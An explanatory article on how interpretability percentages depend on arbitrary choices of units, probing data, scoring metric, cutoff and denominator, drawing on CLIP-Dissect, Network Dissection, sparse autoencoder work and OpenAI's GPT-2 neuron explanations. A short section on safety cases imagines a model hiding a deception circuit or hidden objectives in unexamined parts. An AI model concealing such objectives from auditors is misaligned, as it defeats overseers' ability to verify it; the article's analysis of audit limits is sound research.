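# Arbitrary thresholds behind claims that a fraction of a model is understood

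## How a score becomes a percentage of a model understood

Interpretability research tries to work out how trained neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, turn inputs into outputs. Nobody writes down the rules that such a network follows. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, and researchers then study the result to find out what the network has learned. Papers often report progress as the percentage of a network that is interpretable or explained. That percentage depends on several choices the researchers made before they counted anything, and reasonable people could have made most of them differently.

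Published percentages that seem to show how much of a model is understood can measure very different things. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, called 69.7% of the neurons they studied in an image-recognition network interpretable, meaning that a program found a well-matching word for each of them. A year later Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, reported that their method recovered 79% of the loss reduction that one layer of a small language model provides. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so this figure compares the model's prediction errors before and after a substitution. It could be high even if nobody had found a word for any part of the model. The two figures therefore don't show that the field moved from 70% understood to 79% understood.

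### The parts that people interpret

A neural network is a series of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. The smallest part that researchers usually study is the neuron. For each input to the network, a neuron combines numbers from earlier layers into one number, called its activation. If a neuron has a large activation on photographs of dogs and stays near zero on everything else, it's natural to label it "dog".

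Many neurons are hard to explain because they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues describe one in their language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A leading hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so the same neuron has to help represent several concepts.

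A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the sharing. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item is a feature, meaning a direction in the space of possible activations that may match a concept. In symbols,

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where x is the list of the layer's activations, each d is the direction of one feature, each f is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a fixed offset. Training penalises two things, inaccurate reconstruction and total feature activity, so most of the f's are zero on any one input. The layer that Bricken and colleagues took apart had 512 neurons, and the dictionary they studied most closely had 4,096 features. One of those features responds to Arabic script. No neuron does; the closest match responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

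A circuit is a proposal about how the parts of a model work together, whereas neurons and features are candidates for what the model represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subset of the model's computation, made up of components or features and the connections that carry information between them. In a well-known small example, two attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) together let a model pick up a pattern from its prompt.

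From here on, "unit" means any single part that someone gives an interpretation, whether a neuron or a feature.

### Five choices

To calculate what percentage of a model is understood, researchers have to decide which units count, which inputs to run, which score to use, where to put the cutoff, and what to divide by.

The meaning of a percentage depends on which units are counted. The layer that Bricken and colleagues studied can be described as 512 neurons, as 4,096 features, or as 131,072 features in the largest dictionary they trained on it. "Half the units" could therefore mean 256 neurons or 65,536 features.

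Researchers score an interpretation on a set of inputs called the probing dataset, and the choice of dataset affects the score. The effect is easiest to see in the final layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one known category and anyone can check a proposed label. Oikarinen and Weng ran their labelling method on the final layer of a classifier with 1,000 categories. When they used photographs from the collection that the classifier was built for, the method gave 95.0% of the neurons exactly the right label. When they used CIFAR-100, a different collection with no dogs or birds in it, the figure for the same neurons was 46.2%. *Network Dissection* (2017), an earlier method for labelling neurons in image networks, also depends on the dataset. A neuron that matches a concept missing from the dataset will not score well, however clear the concept is to a person.

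The result also depends on the score, the number that measures how well an interpretation fits. On that same final layer, with the more favourable photographs, Oikarinen and Weng also tried replacing their preferred score with cosine similarity, a standard way of comparing two lists of numbers. The share of correct labels fell from 95.0% to 15.9%. The final layer has an answer key, so it is clear which score is better in this case. Most of the interesting claims are about layers deeper inside the network, where there is no answer key.

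Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, fitted the evaluations from 19 studies into one mathematical framework and found that they differed in four respects: the score, the probing dataset, who or what decides that a concept is present in an input (such as a human rater or another model), and how finely the evaluation divides the input (such as into whole images or single pixels). Settling all four gives a score for each unit, but not a percentage of the model understood.

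Turning scores into a percentage requires a cutoff, the score above which a unit counts as interpretable. *Network Dissection* acknowledges that changing the cutoff changes the number of units that count as concept detectors, but reports that its qualitative results still held.

A percentage also needs a denominator. Of the 4,096 features in their main dictionary, Bricken and colleagues set aside 168 that never activated on 100 million examples and another 292 that activated on fewer than one in a million, which left 3,636. The exclusion is reasonable, since a feature that never activates is hard to interpret. But if all 3,636 were perfectly interpretable, the result would be 100% of the features analysed and 89% of the dictionary. Neither number would be a share of the model, because the model also has an attention block that the dictionary doesn't cover.

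### One set of scores, several headlines

Suppose a laboratory scores the interpretations of 1,000 units on a scale from 0 to 1. Of these, 620 units score above 0.3, 310 above 0.5, and 40 above 0.8. Depending on which threshold it chooses, the laboratory can truthfully report that 62%, 31%, or 4% of the units are interpretable.

Now suppose that 100 of the units never activate, that all of them have low scores, and that the laboratory leaves them out.

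| Cutoff | Units above it | Share of all 1,000 units | Share of the 900 that activate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 620 | 62% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 310 | 31% | 34% |
| 0.8 | 40 | 4% | 4% |

The headline can be anywhere from 4% to 69% without a single new measurement.

A cutoff can still be useful. If nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1, any cutoff in the middle would give about the same percentage. The invented scores are spread out, with 310 units between 0.3 and 0.5 alone, so the percentage depends heavily on where the cutoff is. A cutoff of 0.5 is arbitrary unless it marks a real difference, for example if people could reliably predict what a unit would do when its explanation scored above 0.5 but mostly failed when it scored below.

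### Too broad and too narrow

A wrong explanation can also get a high score. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a toy neuron that activates only on pets. The probing dataset has six pictures. The neuron activates on two dogs and a cat, but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

Two standard measures, recall and precision, give different results here. Recall is the share of the inputs activating the unit that the explanation describes, and precision is the share of the described inputs that activate the unit. The explanation "animal" describes all three pictures that activate the neuron, so its recall is perfect. It also describes the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which do not activate the neuron, so its precision is 3 out of 6. "Dog" has perfect precision because every dog activates the neuron, but its recall is 2 out of 3 because it does not describe the cat.

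Intersection over union (IoU) compares the set of inputs that an explanation describes with the set that activates the unit. It divides the number of inputs in both sets by the number in at least one, so the score is lower when the explanation includes inputs that don't activate the unit or misses inputs that do.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
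| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a cutoff of 0.9 on recall, the label "animal" passes and "dog" fails, while the same cutoff on precision passes "dog" and even "cat" but fails "animal". Either way, the neuron counts as explained, possibly with a wrong label.

One of the most common ways to check a label is to show people the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether the label fits. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall. Raters who see two dogs and a cat can't tell that "animal" is too broad, because they don't see the animals that fail to activate the unit, such as a flamingo.

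Plain accuracy, the share of inputs on which explanation and unit agree, can be misleading when a unit is rarely active. If a unit is active on one input in a thousand, an explanation that matches no inputs still agrees with it 99.9% of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by taking correct concept labels and either deleting half of them at random or adding enough random ones to double their number. A usable score should drop in both cases, but only five passed, including IoU.

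Real features are messier than the toy neuron because they can be active to different degrees. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the text on which Bricken and colleagues trained their model, and 81% of the text on which their Arabic feature is active at all. So "Arabic script" has a recall of 81%. That rises to 98% if only activations above 5 are counted, and falls to 25% among the faintest activations. The score therefore depends on a cutoff for activation, even before anyone chooses what score is high enough.

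### Labels, reconstructions and traced behaviour

The 69.7% figure is the share of neurons that have a label. All neurons count equally, so one that barely affects the output counts as much as one that determines it. The label describes which pictures activate the neuron, and how the network later uses that activation doesn't affect the count.

The 79% figure is the share of performance that the SAE's reconstruction preserves. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with this reconstruction, the predictions got worse by 21% as much as when they set the activations to zero. The calculation doesn't measure human understanding, so an exact copy of the activations would score 100% without explaining anything. The researchers advise caution with the number, partly because they don't think all their features are cleanly interpretable.

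Circuit research produces another kind of figure, the share of a behaviour that someone has traced. Researchers choose a behaviour, propose a circuit for it, and test how much of the behaviour depends on that circuit. One measure that Barez and colleagues propose is the fraction of prompts on which interfering with the circuit has a meaningful effect. A threshold, τ, determines which effects count as meaningful, but the formula does not specify its value. A high result applies only to the chosen behaviour on the chosen prompts, not to the rest of what the model does.

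The share of features labelled and the share of loss recovered cannot be multiplied to give the percentage of a layer that is understood. If a dictionary recovers 79% of the loss and 90% of its features have labels, it does not follow that 71% of the layer is understood, because the unlabelled 10% could be responsible for a small part of the layer's performance or for most of it. Someone who writes that "79% of the model is understood" because 79% of the loss is recovered is treating a measure of reconstruction as a measure of understanding.

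### What a safety argument needs

Nuclear power and other dangerous industries use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which examines how the practice might carry over to advanced AI, quotes a standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The evidence has to put a limit on how often the system does serious harm, or on the conditions under which it does. This is hard to do when the harm is rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) calculates that at a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output means about one harmful output every day.

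Looking inside a model is appealing because ordinary testing has limits. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can behave well throughout a small trial and still give out dangerous information somewhere in billions of requests. *Position* (2026) adds that governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, and argues that test performance cannot establish this.

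A researcher who finds one dangerous mechanism has learned something important, even if the other 95% of the model is not understood. But a partial search that finds nothing does not show that the mechanism is absent. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports that it found no circuit for deception; the circuit may be in the other 70%. They recommend that such a team state exactly which parts it searched, rather than announce that no deception circuit exists.

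Raising the percentage helps less than one might hope, because harmful behaviour may not be spread evenly across a network. The 30.3% of neurons without a good enough label could be involved in all of a network's dangerous behaviour or none of it, and the figure would be 69.7% either way. The labelled neurons could also be involved in ways their labels miss, since the labels come from a probing dataset that may contain no example of the rare situation that matters. Loss recovered shows this problem especially clearly because it is an average over ordinary text. A behaviour that appears once in a million prompts contributes almost nothing to that average, so a reconstruction could lose the behaviour entirely and still recover 79% or even 99% of the loss.

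## Overlap and similarity cutoffs in image models

Cutoffs are easiest to examine in image models, because people can mark which pixels of a photograph show grass or a wheel and then compare a unit's activity with the marks. *Network Dissection*, by David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues at MIT, scores the overlap between the two from 0 to 1 and counts a unit as a concept detector if its score is above 0.04. The team put the scores of individual units online, so anyone can change the cutoff and count again.

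### How a unit becomes a detector

The method starts from Broden, an image collection that Bau and colleagues combined from several existing ones. It covers 1,197 visual concepts, each with at least 10 images. Labels for objects, parts and materials mark individual pixels, while a texture or scene label applies to a whole image. A program added one of eleven colour names to every pixel. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

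The networks are convolutional, so each unit repeats the same calculation at many positions in an image and produces a grid of activations. For each unit, the researchers find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole image collection. They then enlarge each grid to the size of its image, and the area where the activation reaches that level is the unit's mask.

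They then compare the mask with the pixels that carry a given label. For unit k and concept c,

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M ∩ L| ÷ Σ |M ∪ L|

where M is the unit's mask in an image, L is the set of pixels labelled with the concept, and the vertical bars count pixels. Both sums run only over images that have at least one label of the same category as the concept. A photograph without any texture labels, for instance, plays no part in the score for "striped".

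The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's label, and the unit counts as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04. To describe a layer, the researchers count the different concepts that have at least one detector.

IoU is a reasonable score, one of the five that passed the sanity checks of Oikarinen and colleagues. The 0.04 cutoff is harder to defend. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls it surprisingly low and complains that it isn't explained. Bau and colleagues defend their qualitative results, though not the number, by pointing out that the networks stay in the same order when the cutoff changes. This argument covers statements such as "ResNet has more detectors than AlexNet" (two well-known image networks), but not statements such as "26% of this layer is interpretable".

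### Recounting one layer

MIT CSAIL's *101/384 units covering 38 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists every unit in the third convolutional layer of an AlexNet, along with the concept each unit matches best and its IoU with that concept. At the published cutoff of 0.04, 101 of the 384 units (26%) pass. Here is the same list under other cutoffs.

| Cutoff | Units that pass | Share of the 384 units | Texture detectors | Object detectors |
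|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 181 | 47% | 89 | 68 |
| 0.04 (published) | 101 | 26% | 57 | 31 |
| 0.06 | 57 | 15% | 38 | 14 |
| 0.08 | 29 | 8% | 23 | 5 |

The list gives scores to two decimals, so every row except the published one is approximate. Between 40 and 57 units would pass a strict cutoff of 0.06, and between 18 and 29 would pass a strict cutoff of 0.08. Either way, doubling the cutoff removes more than two thirds of the detectors.

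The scores have no gap around 0.04 that would justify a cutoff there. Of the 40 units whose scores round to 0.04, 17 pass and 23 fail.

The cutoff also affects a qualitative conclusion, the mix of concepts the layer appears to detect. At a cutoff of 0.03, the layer has 68 object detectors and 89 texture detectors, so it appears to handle both. At 0.08, it has 5 object detectors and 23 texture detectors, so it appears to be a texture layer.

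Human judgement gave a different estimate of how many units are interpretable. Bau and colleagues asked online raters about the third layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. The raters found 247 of the 384 units (64%) interpretable, and for those units they accepted the automatic label as a good description 54% of the time. Some of the gap comes from concepts missing from Broden.

### How far the rankings hold

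Moving the cutoff can change which network has more detectors, though it's plausible that networks usually keep their order. Suppose network A has 100 units that score 0.05 and network B has 40 units that score 0.10. A has more detectors at a cutoff of 0.04, and B has more at 0.06. The order stays the same at every cutoff only if one network never has fewer units above the cutoff than the other. Concepts within the AlexNet layer do change order. At 0.04 the layer has nine detectors for grass and four for lined textures, but at 0.08 it has two for grass and three for lined textures.

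Even with the cutoff fixed, the ranking of networks depends on what is counted. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account by the same team, Zhou, Bau and colleagues compared networks by the number of different concepts they detect, and ResNet came first. When they divided that number by the number of units in the layer, VGG, an older and narrower network, came first. They prefer the undivided number because it reflects the range of concepts a network covers, but note that it may favour large networks.

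Counting units instead of concepts can also reverse the ranking of two layers. Two more of the lab's lists, both for layers of 256 units, are titled *60/256 units covering 16 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* and *48/256 units covering 21 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*. The first layer ranks higher by number of detectors, but the second covers more concepts. Freiesleben mentions an extreme case of duplication, a ResNet with 37 units that all match "airplane", which add 37 to a count of units but only one to a count of concepts.

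The choice of what to count also affects how much a layer appears to improve during training. At a cutoff of IoU ≥ 0.04, one layer had 88 of 256 units covering 29 concepts early in training, and 102 units covering 64 concepts late in training. Its interpretability rose 16% if measured by units, but more than doubled if measured by concepts.

Changing an earlier cutoff in the procedure, the 0.5% activation level, can change the label itself. Zhou and colleagues varied the level from 0.25% to 4% and found that at looser levels, more units matched generic concepts such as colours and textures. For example, they show one unit that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses, but the best match for both is the colour brown if the mask includes weaker activations. They chose a tight level to bring out specific concepts, which is a sensible aim. But "horse" then describes the unit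 at its most active 0.5% of positions, and "brown" may better describe what it does the rest of the time.

### What an overlap of 0.04 requires

The IoU scale is misleading, because a mask that covers 0.5% of the pixels can't have a high IoU with anything large. An IoU of 0.04 sounds like almost no overlap, and Freiesleben makes a similar point about the best units that Bau and colleagues display, which reach only about 0.30.

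Take an idealised case in which the mask covers a share m of all pixels and the concept covers a share c. If the two have nothing to do with each other, they overlap on a share m × c, and the expected IoU is roughly

mc ÷ (m + c − mc).

IoU is highest when the smaller area lies entirely inside the larger one, and it then equals the smaller area divided by the larger. If a unit's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 5%, the IoU expected by chance is 0.0046 and the maximum is 0.10. An IoU of 0.04 is respectable in this case, because it is nearly nine times the chance level and requires 42% of the unit's mask to fall on the concept.

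| Share of pixels the concept covers | IoU by chance | Highest possible IoU | Share of the mask that must fall on the concept to reach 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.003 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.005 | 0.10 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.05 | 81% |
| 12.5% | 0.005 | 0.04 | 100% |

The main problem with the IoU cutoff of 0.04 is that it sets a different standard for concepts of different sizes. A unit whose mask covers 0.5% of the pixels passes as a detector of a small concept if 12% of the mask overlaps the concept, but 81% must overlap if the concept fills a tenth of the pixels. If the concept covers more than 12.5% or less than 0.02% of the pixels, no such unit can pass, however closely it follows the concept.

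A unit can also pass while picking up little of the concept. For the concept that covers 5% of the pixels, a unit that just reaches the cutoff has a precision of 42% but a recall of only 4%, which means it stays below its activation level on 96% of the concept's pixels.

Actual scores differ from these calculations because they use only the images annotated for the relevant category. A unit that is most active on the texture photographs will have a mask that covers more than 0.5% of them. If the mask covers 2% of those images and a concept covers 5%, the chance level is 0.014 and the ceiling is 0.40. Both numbers therefore vary by unit and category, so the texture and object scores in the recount are not strictly comparable.

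Colours are the exception, since every pixel has a colour name and no image drops out. If eleven colours shared the pixels equally, each would cover about 9% and the ceiling would be 0.055. A unit that fired only on one of those colours would pass a cutoff of 0.04 but could not pass one of 0.06. In the AlexNet list, three units pass as colour detectors, two for red and one for blue. The best, a red detector, scores 0.08, which is possible only because red is rarer than the average colour. The number of colour detectors therefore depends partly on how common each colour is in photographs.

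*Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) still used the 0.04 cutoff for networks that read chest X-rays. One of its two datasets marks eight diseases with rectangular boxes. These boxes differ in size from the labelled pixel regions in everyday photographs, so 0.04 is not an equally strict cutoff for both. The researchers acknowledge that the cutoff affects the number of detectors and say they are interested in comparing models. This repeats the original defence of the cutoff, which is fair as long as nobody quotes the count on its own.

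### The best of 1,197 concepts

The chance level of about 0.005 is an average for one concept, but each unit is compared with 1,197 concepts, and only the best match counts.

If each of 1,197 unrelated concepts had a 1% chance of passing the cutoff, independently of the others, a unit that detects nothing would have about 12 false matches on average. The probability of at least one false match would be 1 − 0.99¹¹⁹⁷, or 99.9994%. Reducing that probability to 5% would require a false-match rate of about 1 in 23,000 for each concept.

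The 1% is an assumption, and the real rate could be far lower. Concepts also overlap (most wheels appear with a car or a bicycle), so the 1,197 labels give fewer than 1,197 independent tries. With the equivalent of 100 tries, the probability of a false match would still be 63%. False matches are most likely among the rarest concepts, where a few chance overlaps in ten or so images can make up a large part of the total.

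Bau and colleagues tested whether their detectors could be chance matches produced by the search. They replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer with random mixtures of those units, using a rotation that preserves all the information in the layer's activations. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The search covered the same 1,197 concepts before and after, so most of the original detectors must reflect something particular about the individual units. The remaining 20% is not an estimate of the false matches, because mixtures of trained units still contain things the network has learned. A network that has learned almost nothing provides a harder test, and MIT CSAIL's *55/384 units covering 10 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* gives the result for an AlexNet layer after only nine training steps.

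One alternative to a fixed cutoff is a test of statistical significance. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) worry that small IoU scores could be due to chance. They replace IoU with the AUC, which is the probability that a unit responds more strongly to a random image with the concept than to a random image without it. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless label and 1 for a perfect one. A standard test then gives each label a p-value, the probability of an AUC at least that extreme if the concept made no difference to the unit. In one of their examples, a poor label for a unit has a p-value of 0.35, while the labels from their method all have p-values below 0.005.

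The significance test addresses the worry about randomness better than the 0.04 cutoff does, but it's a weak standard for understanding. Bykov and colleagues use 50,000 photographs from 1,000 classes, and with that many images a tiny effect is significant. A label that covers one class of 50 images needs an AUC of about 0.58 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A broad category covering half the photographs would need only about 0.505, which is barely better than a coin toss. The p-value also doesn't account for the method having picked the label with the highest AUC from well over a thousand candidates.

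*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) uses a test that accounts for the number of candidate concepts. Its null hypothesis is that no neuron has a special association with any concept. One of its statistics, selectivity, measures how much of a neuron's total association falls on a single concept. If there are C concepts, the probability that an unrelated neuron-concept pair has a selectivity above s is (1 − s) raised to the power C − 1. About 5% of unrelated pairs would exceed 0.03 with 100 concepts, or 0.003 with 1,000. A cutoff based on this formula therefore falls as the list of concepts grows, unlike the fixed cutoff of 0.04.

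### A cutoff calibrated on human ratings

Oikarinen and Weng tried to make their cutoff meaningful by tying it to people's judgments of the labels. Their method, CLIP-Dissect, uses CLIP, a model trained on images and captions that can estimate how well any text fits any image. For each neuron, the method searches 20,000 common English words for the one that best fits the 100 images that activate the neuron most. It marks down words that would fit the top images of other neurons just as well. The resulting similarity score has no natural units, and few readers could say whether 0.16 is high or low.

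The researchers collected ratings for 50 random neurons from each of five layers in two networks. Two evaluators looked at the ten images that activate each neuron most and decided whether the label matched them. "Yes" counted as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, and the average over all neurons was 0.655. The researchers then chose the lowest cutoff at which the passing neurons had an average rating of at least 0.75, which was 0.16. By that rule, 69.7% of the neurons count as interpretable in a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places, and 77.8% in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

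Calibrating the cutoff to an average rating of 0.75 is an improvement on 0.04, because the similarity score tracks description quality and readers can form an opinion about an average rating. But the calibration only moves the arbitrary choice from the similarity score to the target rating, where it is easier to see and argue about. With a target of 0.65, no cutoff would have been necessary, because all the neurons together already average 0.655, and both networks would have been 100% interpretable. A target of 0.9 would have given a lower percentage than 0.75 did, from the same neurons with the same labels.

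The neurons below the cutoff are not a group without explanations, either. They average 0.53. Oikarinen and Weng suggest reading an average rating as the share of neurons that the labels describe well. On that reading, and assuming that the averages hold for the whole ResNet-18, 1,000 of its neurons would divide up like this:

| | Good label | Poor label |
|---|---|---|
| Above the cutoff (697) | 523 | 174 |
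| Below the cutoff (303) | 159 | 144 |

About 174 neurons would count as interpretable despite a poor label, and 159 would count as uninterpretable despite a good one. These errors nearly cancel by luck, so the headline figure of 69.7% is close to the 68% of neurons with good labels. The close match doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether a particular neuron's label is right.

Judging from the averages, only about 58% of the rated neurons passed, which is lower than either headline figure. This is probably because the evaluators saw 50 neurons from every layer, whereas a percentage for the whole network gives more weight to layers with more neurons. Quality also varies a good deal between layers: in the ResNet-18, the average rating was 0.81 in the first layer tested and 0.41 in the fourth.

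The ratings have other weaknesses. The two evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of the neurons, although one said "yes" and the other "no" for only 2.4%. In a later, larger study with paid online raters and a five-point scale, CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged 3.57, while labels drawn at random from the word list averaged 2.61, well above the bottom of the scale. Any target for "good enough" should therefore be set relative to the average for random labels rather than the bottom of the scale.

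The evaluators also saw only ten images per neuron. For the neurons with the highest similarity scores, Oikarinen and Weng also looked at images that produced weaker activations. The labels tended to fit the top 0.1% of images well, but many images in the top 1% and 5% showed quite different things with only a slight connection to the label. A neuron can meet the 0.75 standard on its most extreme activations and do something else on most of the images it responds to.

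A cutoff can be easy to understand and still ignore how often a neuron responds to images outside its labeled concept. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) confirms a label if at least 80% of new images of the concept activate the neuron, and 32 of 64 neurons pass. One of them, labeled "snowy mountain", is active on 95% of the pictures of snowy mountains, but also on 53% of the pictures of other things. Another passes with exactly 80%. The study adds a significance test, which 29 of the 32 pass. An earlier run with a different image collection and network confirmed 19 neurons under the same 80% rule.

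In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) used CLIP-Dissect to track what neurons respond to while a network trains, and redrew their charts of interpretable neurons with several cutoffs. The counts changed, but the main pattern held for most of the cutoffs, with textures and other simple features in the earlier layers and objects and scenes in the later ones. At the highest cutoffs, some layers had no interpretable neurons left and the pattern disappeared. This supports Bau and colleagues' defence, but only within a reasonable range of cutoffs.

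Counts of interpretable neurons are hard to compare even within one research group. Khan and colleagues trained several ResNet-18 networks on part of the same collection of places and found an average of 106 interpretable neurons among the 512 in the second-to-last layer. That is 21%, while CLIP-Dissect had reported 69.7% for a whole ResNet-18. The two studies differed in their networks, layers, similarity functions and lists of concepts, so a reader can't tell from the percentages alone how much of the difference comes from the networks.

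## OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 neurons and the 0.8 score

The image studies compared neurons with labelled photographs, but large collections of text don't come with every concept marked on every word. So in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. GPT-4 also helped score the explanations, on a scale where a perfect one gets 1. OpenAI announced that over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had explanations that scored at least 0.8.

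OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the explanations score poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons aren't very interesting. People also wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, so the 0.3% figure reflects GPT-4's ability in 2023 and doesn't show that the other neurons can't be explained. It's less clear whether even the neurons scoring above 0.8 have been explained.

### How GPT-4 scored an explanation

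GPT-2 XL processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron has an activation for every token. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of university course notes, describes how OpenAI produced explanations of these neurons. OpenAI's researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 excerpts and picked out those that activated a given neuron most strongly. They gave GPT-4 some of these excerpts with the activations, and it wrote a short explanation of the neuron, such as "days of the week".

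GPT-4 then had to predict the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. For every token in a set of excerpts, it estimated the activation on a scale from 0 to 10, a step that the researchers call simulation. The explanation score is the correlation between the simulated activations and the real ones:

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) ÷ √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²]

where a is a token's real activation, s is its simulated activation, a bar marks an average, and the sums run over all the tokens in the excerpts. If r is 1, the simulated activations rise and fall exactly in step with the real ones. If r is 0, they don't rise and fall together at all.

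Correlation was the cheap option. The researchers' gold standard was ablation scoring, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL is running and measures how much the model's predictions change. As a comparison, it also replaces them with the neuron's average activation:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations ÷ change with average activation)

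This would show whether an explanation captures what matters to the rest of the model, but it takes too much compute to run on every neuron. Bills and colleagues found that correlation was a reasonable substitute, and that people preferred the explanations with higher scores. So the explanation score carries some information about quality.

The score also depends on which model does the simulating. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) used three simulators to score the same GPT-4 explanations of 400 of these neurons. The average score was 0.160 with GPT-4, 0.197 with a commercial model called Jev, and 0.125 with a small open Llama model.

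### What a correlation of 0.8 leaves unexplained

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that the predictions account for. Predictions that score 0.8 therefore account for 64% of the variation in a neuron's activations and leave 36% unexplained. Even after the best possible rescaling, their typical error is 60% as large as the error from always guessing the neuron's average activation.

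The gap is easier to picture for a neuron that is simply on or off. If the neuron is rarely on, and the explanation also describes few tokens, the correlation is close to

√(precision × recall).

An explanation could then score 0.8 if it covers every token that activates the neuron, but 36% of the tokens it describes don't activate it. It could also score 0.8 if all the tokens it describes activate the neuron, but it misses 36% of the tokens that do.

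OpenAI interprets a score of 0.8 to mean that, "according to GPT-4", an explanation accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". This leaves out weaker activations, which make up most of what many neurons do.

The announcement doesn't give a reason for setting the cutoff at 0.8, and a slightly lower one would change the reported fraction considerably. Atkinson and Feucht mention that a score of 0.718 is higher than the scores of roughly 98.5% of the neurons, so a cutoff there would pass about 1.5% of them instead of 0.3%. The median score in Chen's sample is 0.099, so a cutoff of 0.1 would pass almost half of that sample. A neuron that scores 0.1 clearly isn't explained, but a cutoff of 0.7 is about as easy to defend as 0.8.

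Bills and colleagues searched one layer for combinations of neurons that GPT-4 could explain well. The combinations they found had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons. Some of this large increase may be a real gain in understanding, but the search adjusted each combination to raise its score, so the high scores aren't independent evidence that the explanations are right.

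### Why the choice of excerpts matters

Explanations are hard to score on random text because most neurons are rarely active. If a neuron is active on one token in 1,000, ten random excerpts of 64 tokens each would contain no activation about 53% of the time, leaving nothing to correlate. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds only to Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. Ten random excerpts of that length would contain no activation of the feature 94% of the time.

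To guarantee that the neuron activates on some of the text, Bills and colleagues also used top-and-random scoring, which combines five of the excerpts that activate the neuron most with five random ones. However, this method makes explanations that are too broad look better than they are.

Suppose the explanation for the neuron that is active on one token in 1,000 describes that token and nine others. In ordinary text, nine out of ten tokens that fit the explanation don't activate the neuron. Now suppose the sample contains 1,000 ordinary tokens and 1,000 of the neuron's top-activating tokens.

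| | 1,000 ordinary tokens | The same tokens plus 1,000 top-activating ones |
|---|---|---|
| Described, neuron active | 1 | 1,001 |
| Described, neuron inactive | 9 | 9 |
| Precision | 10% | 99% |
| Correlation | 0.31 | 0.99 |

The explanation goes from far below the 0.8 cutoff to nearly perfect, although neither the neuron nor the explanation has changed.

The real procedure is less extreme than this, because half of the excerpts are top-activating and most of the tokens in them are ordinary. If each of the five top excerpts contains one token that activates the neuron, precision would be about 50% and the correlation about 0.70 across the ten excerpts. That is still more than double the correlation on ordinary text. The correlation would also vary between samples, and about one sample in eight would reach 0.8 by chance.

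Rarer mistakes are even harder to catch. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hypothetical neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 mentions 2001, there is a 0.5% chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does. Otherwise, the explanation can get a perfect score despite being wrong about half of what it describes.

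OpenAI's researchers found a neuron that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an explanation that covers every "stop" got a high score. In a later paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), OpenAI researchers acknowledged that the score "disproportionately depends on recall", and warned that the problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific. EleutherAI, a research group that built scoring methods that take less compute, found that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision for those methods too. An informal check in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about half of the features examined had near-perfect descriptions, while the rest had descriptions that were too broad to varying degrees.

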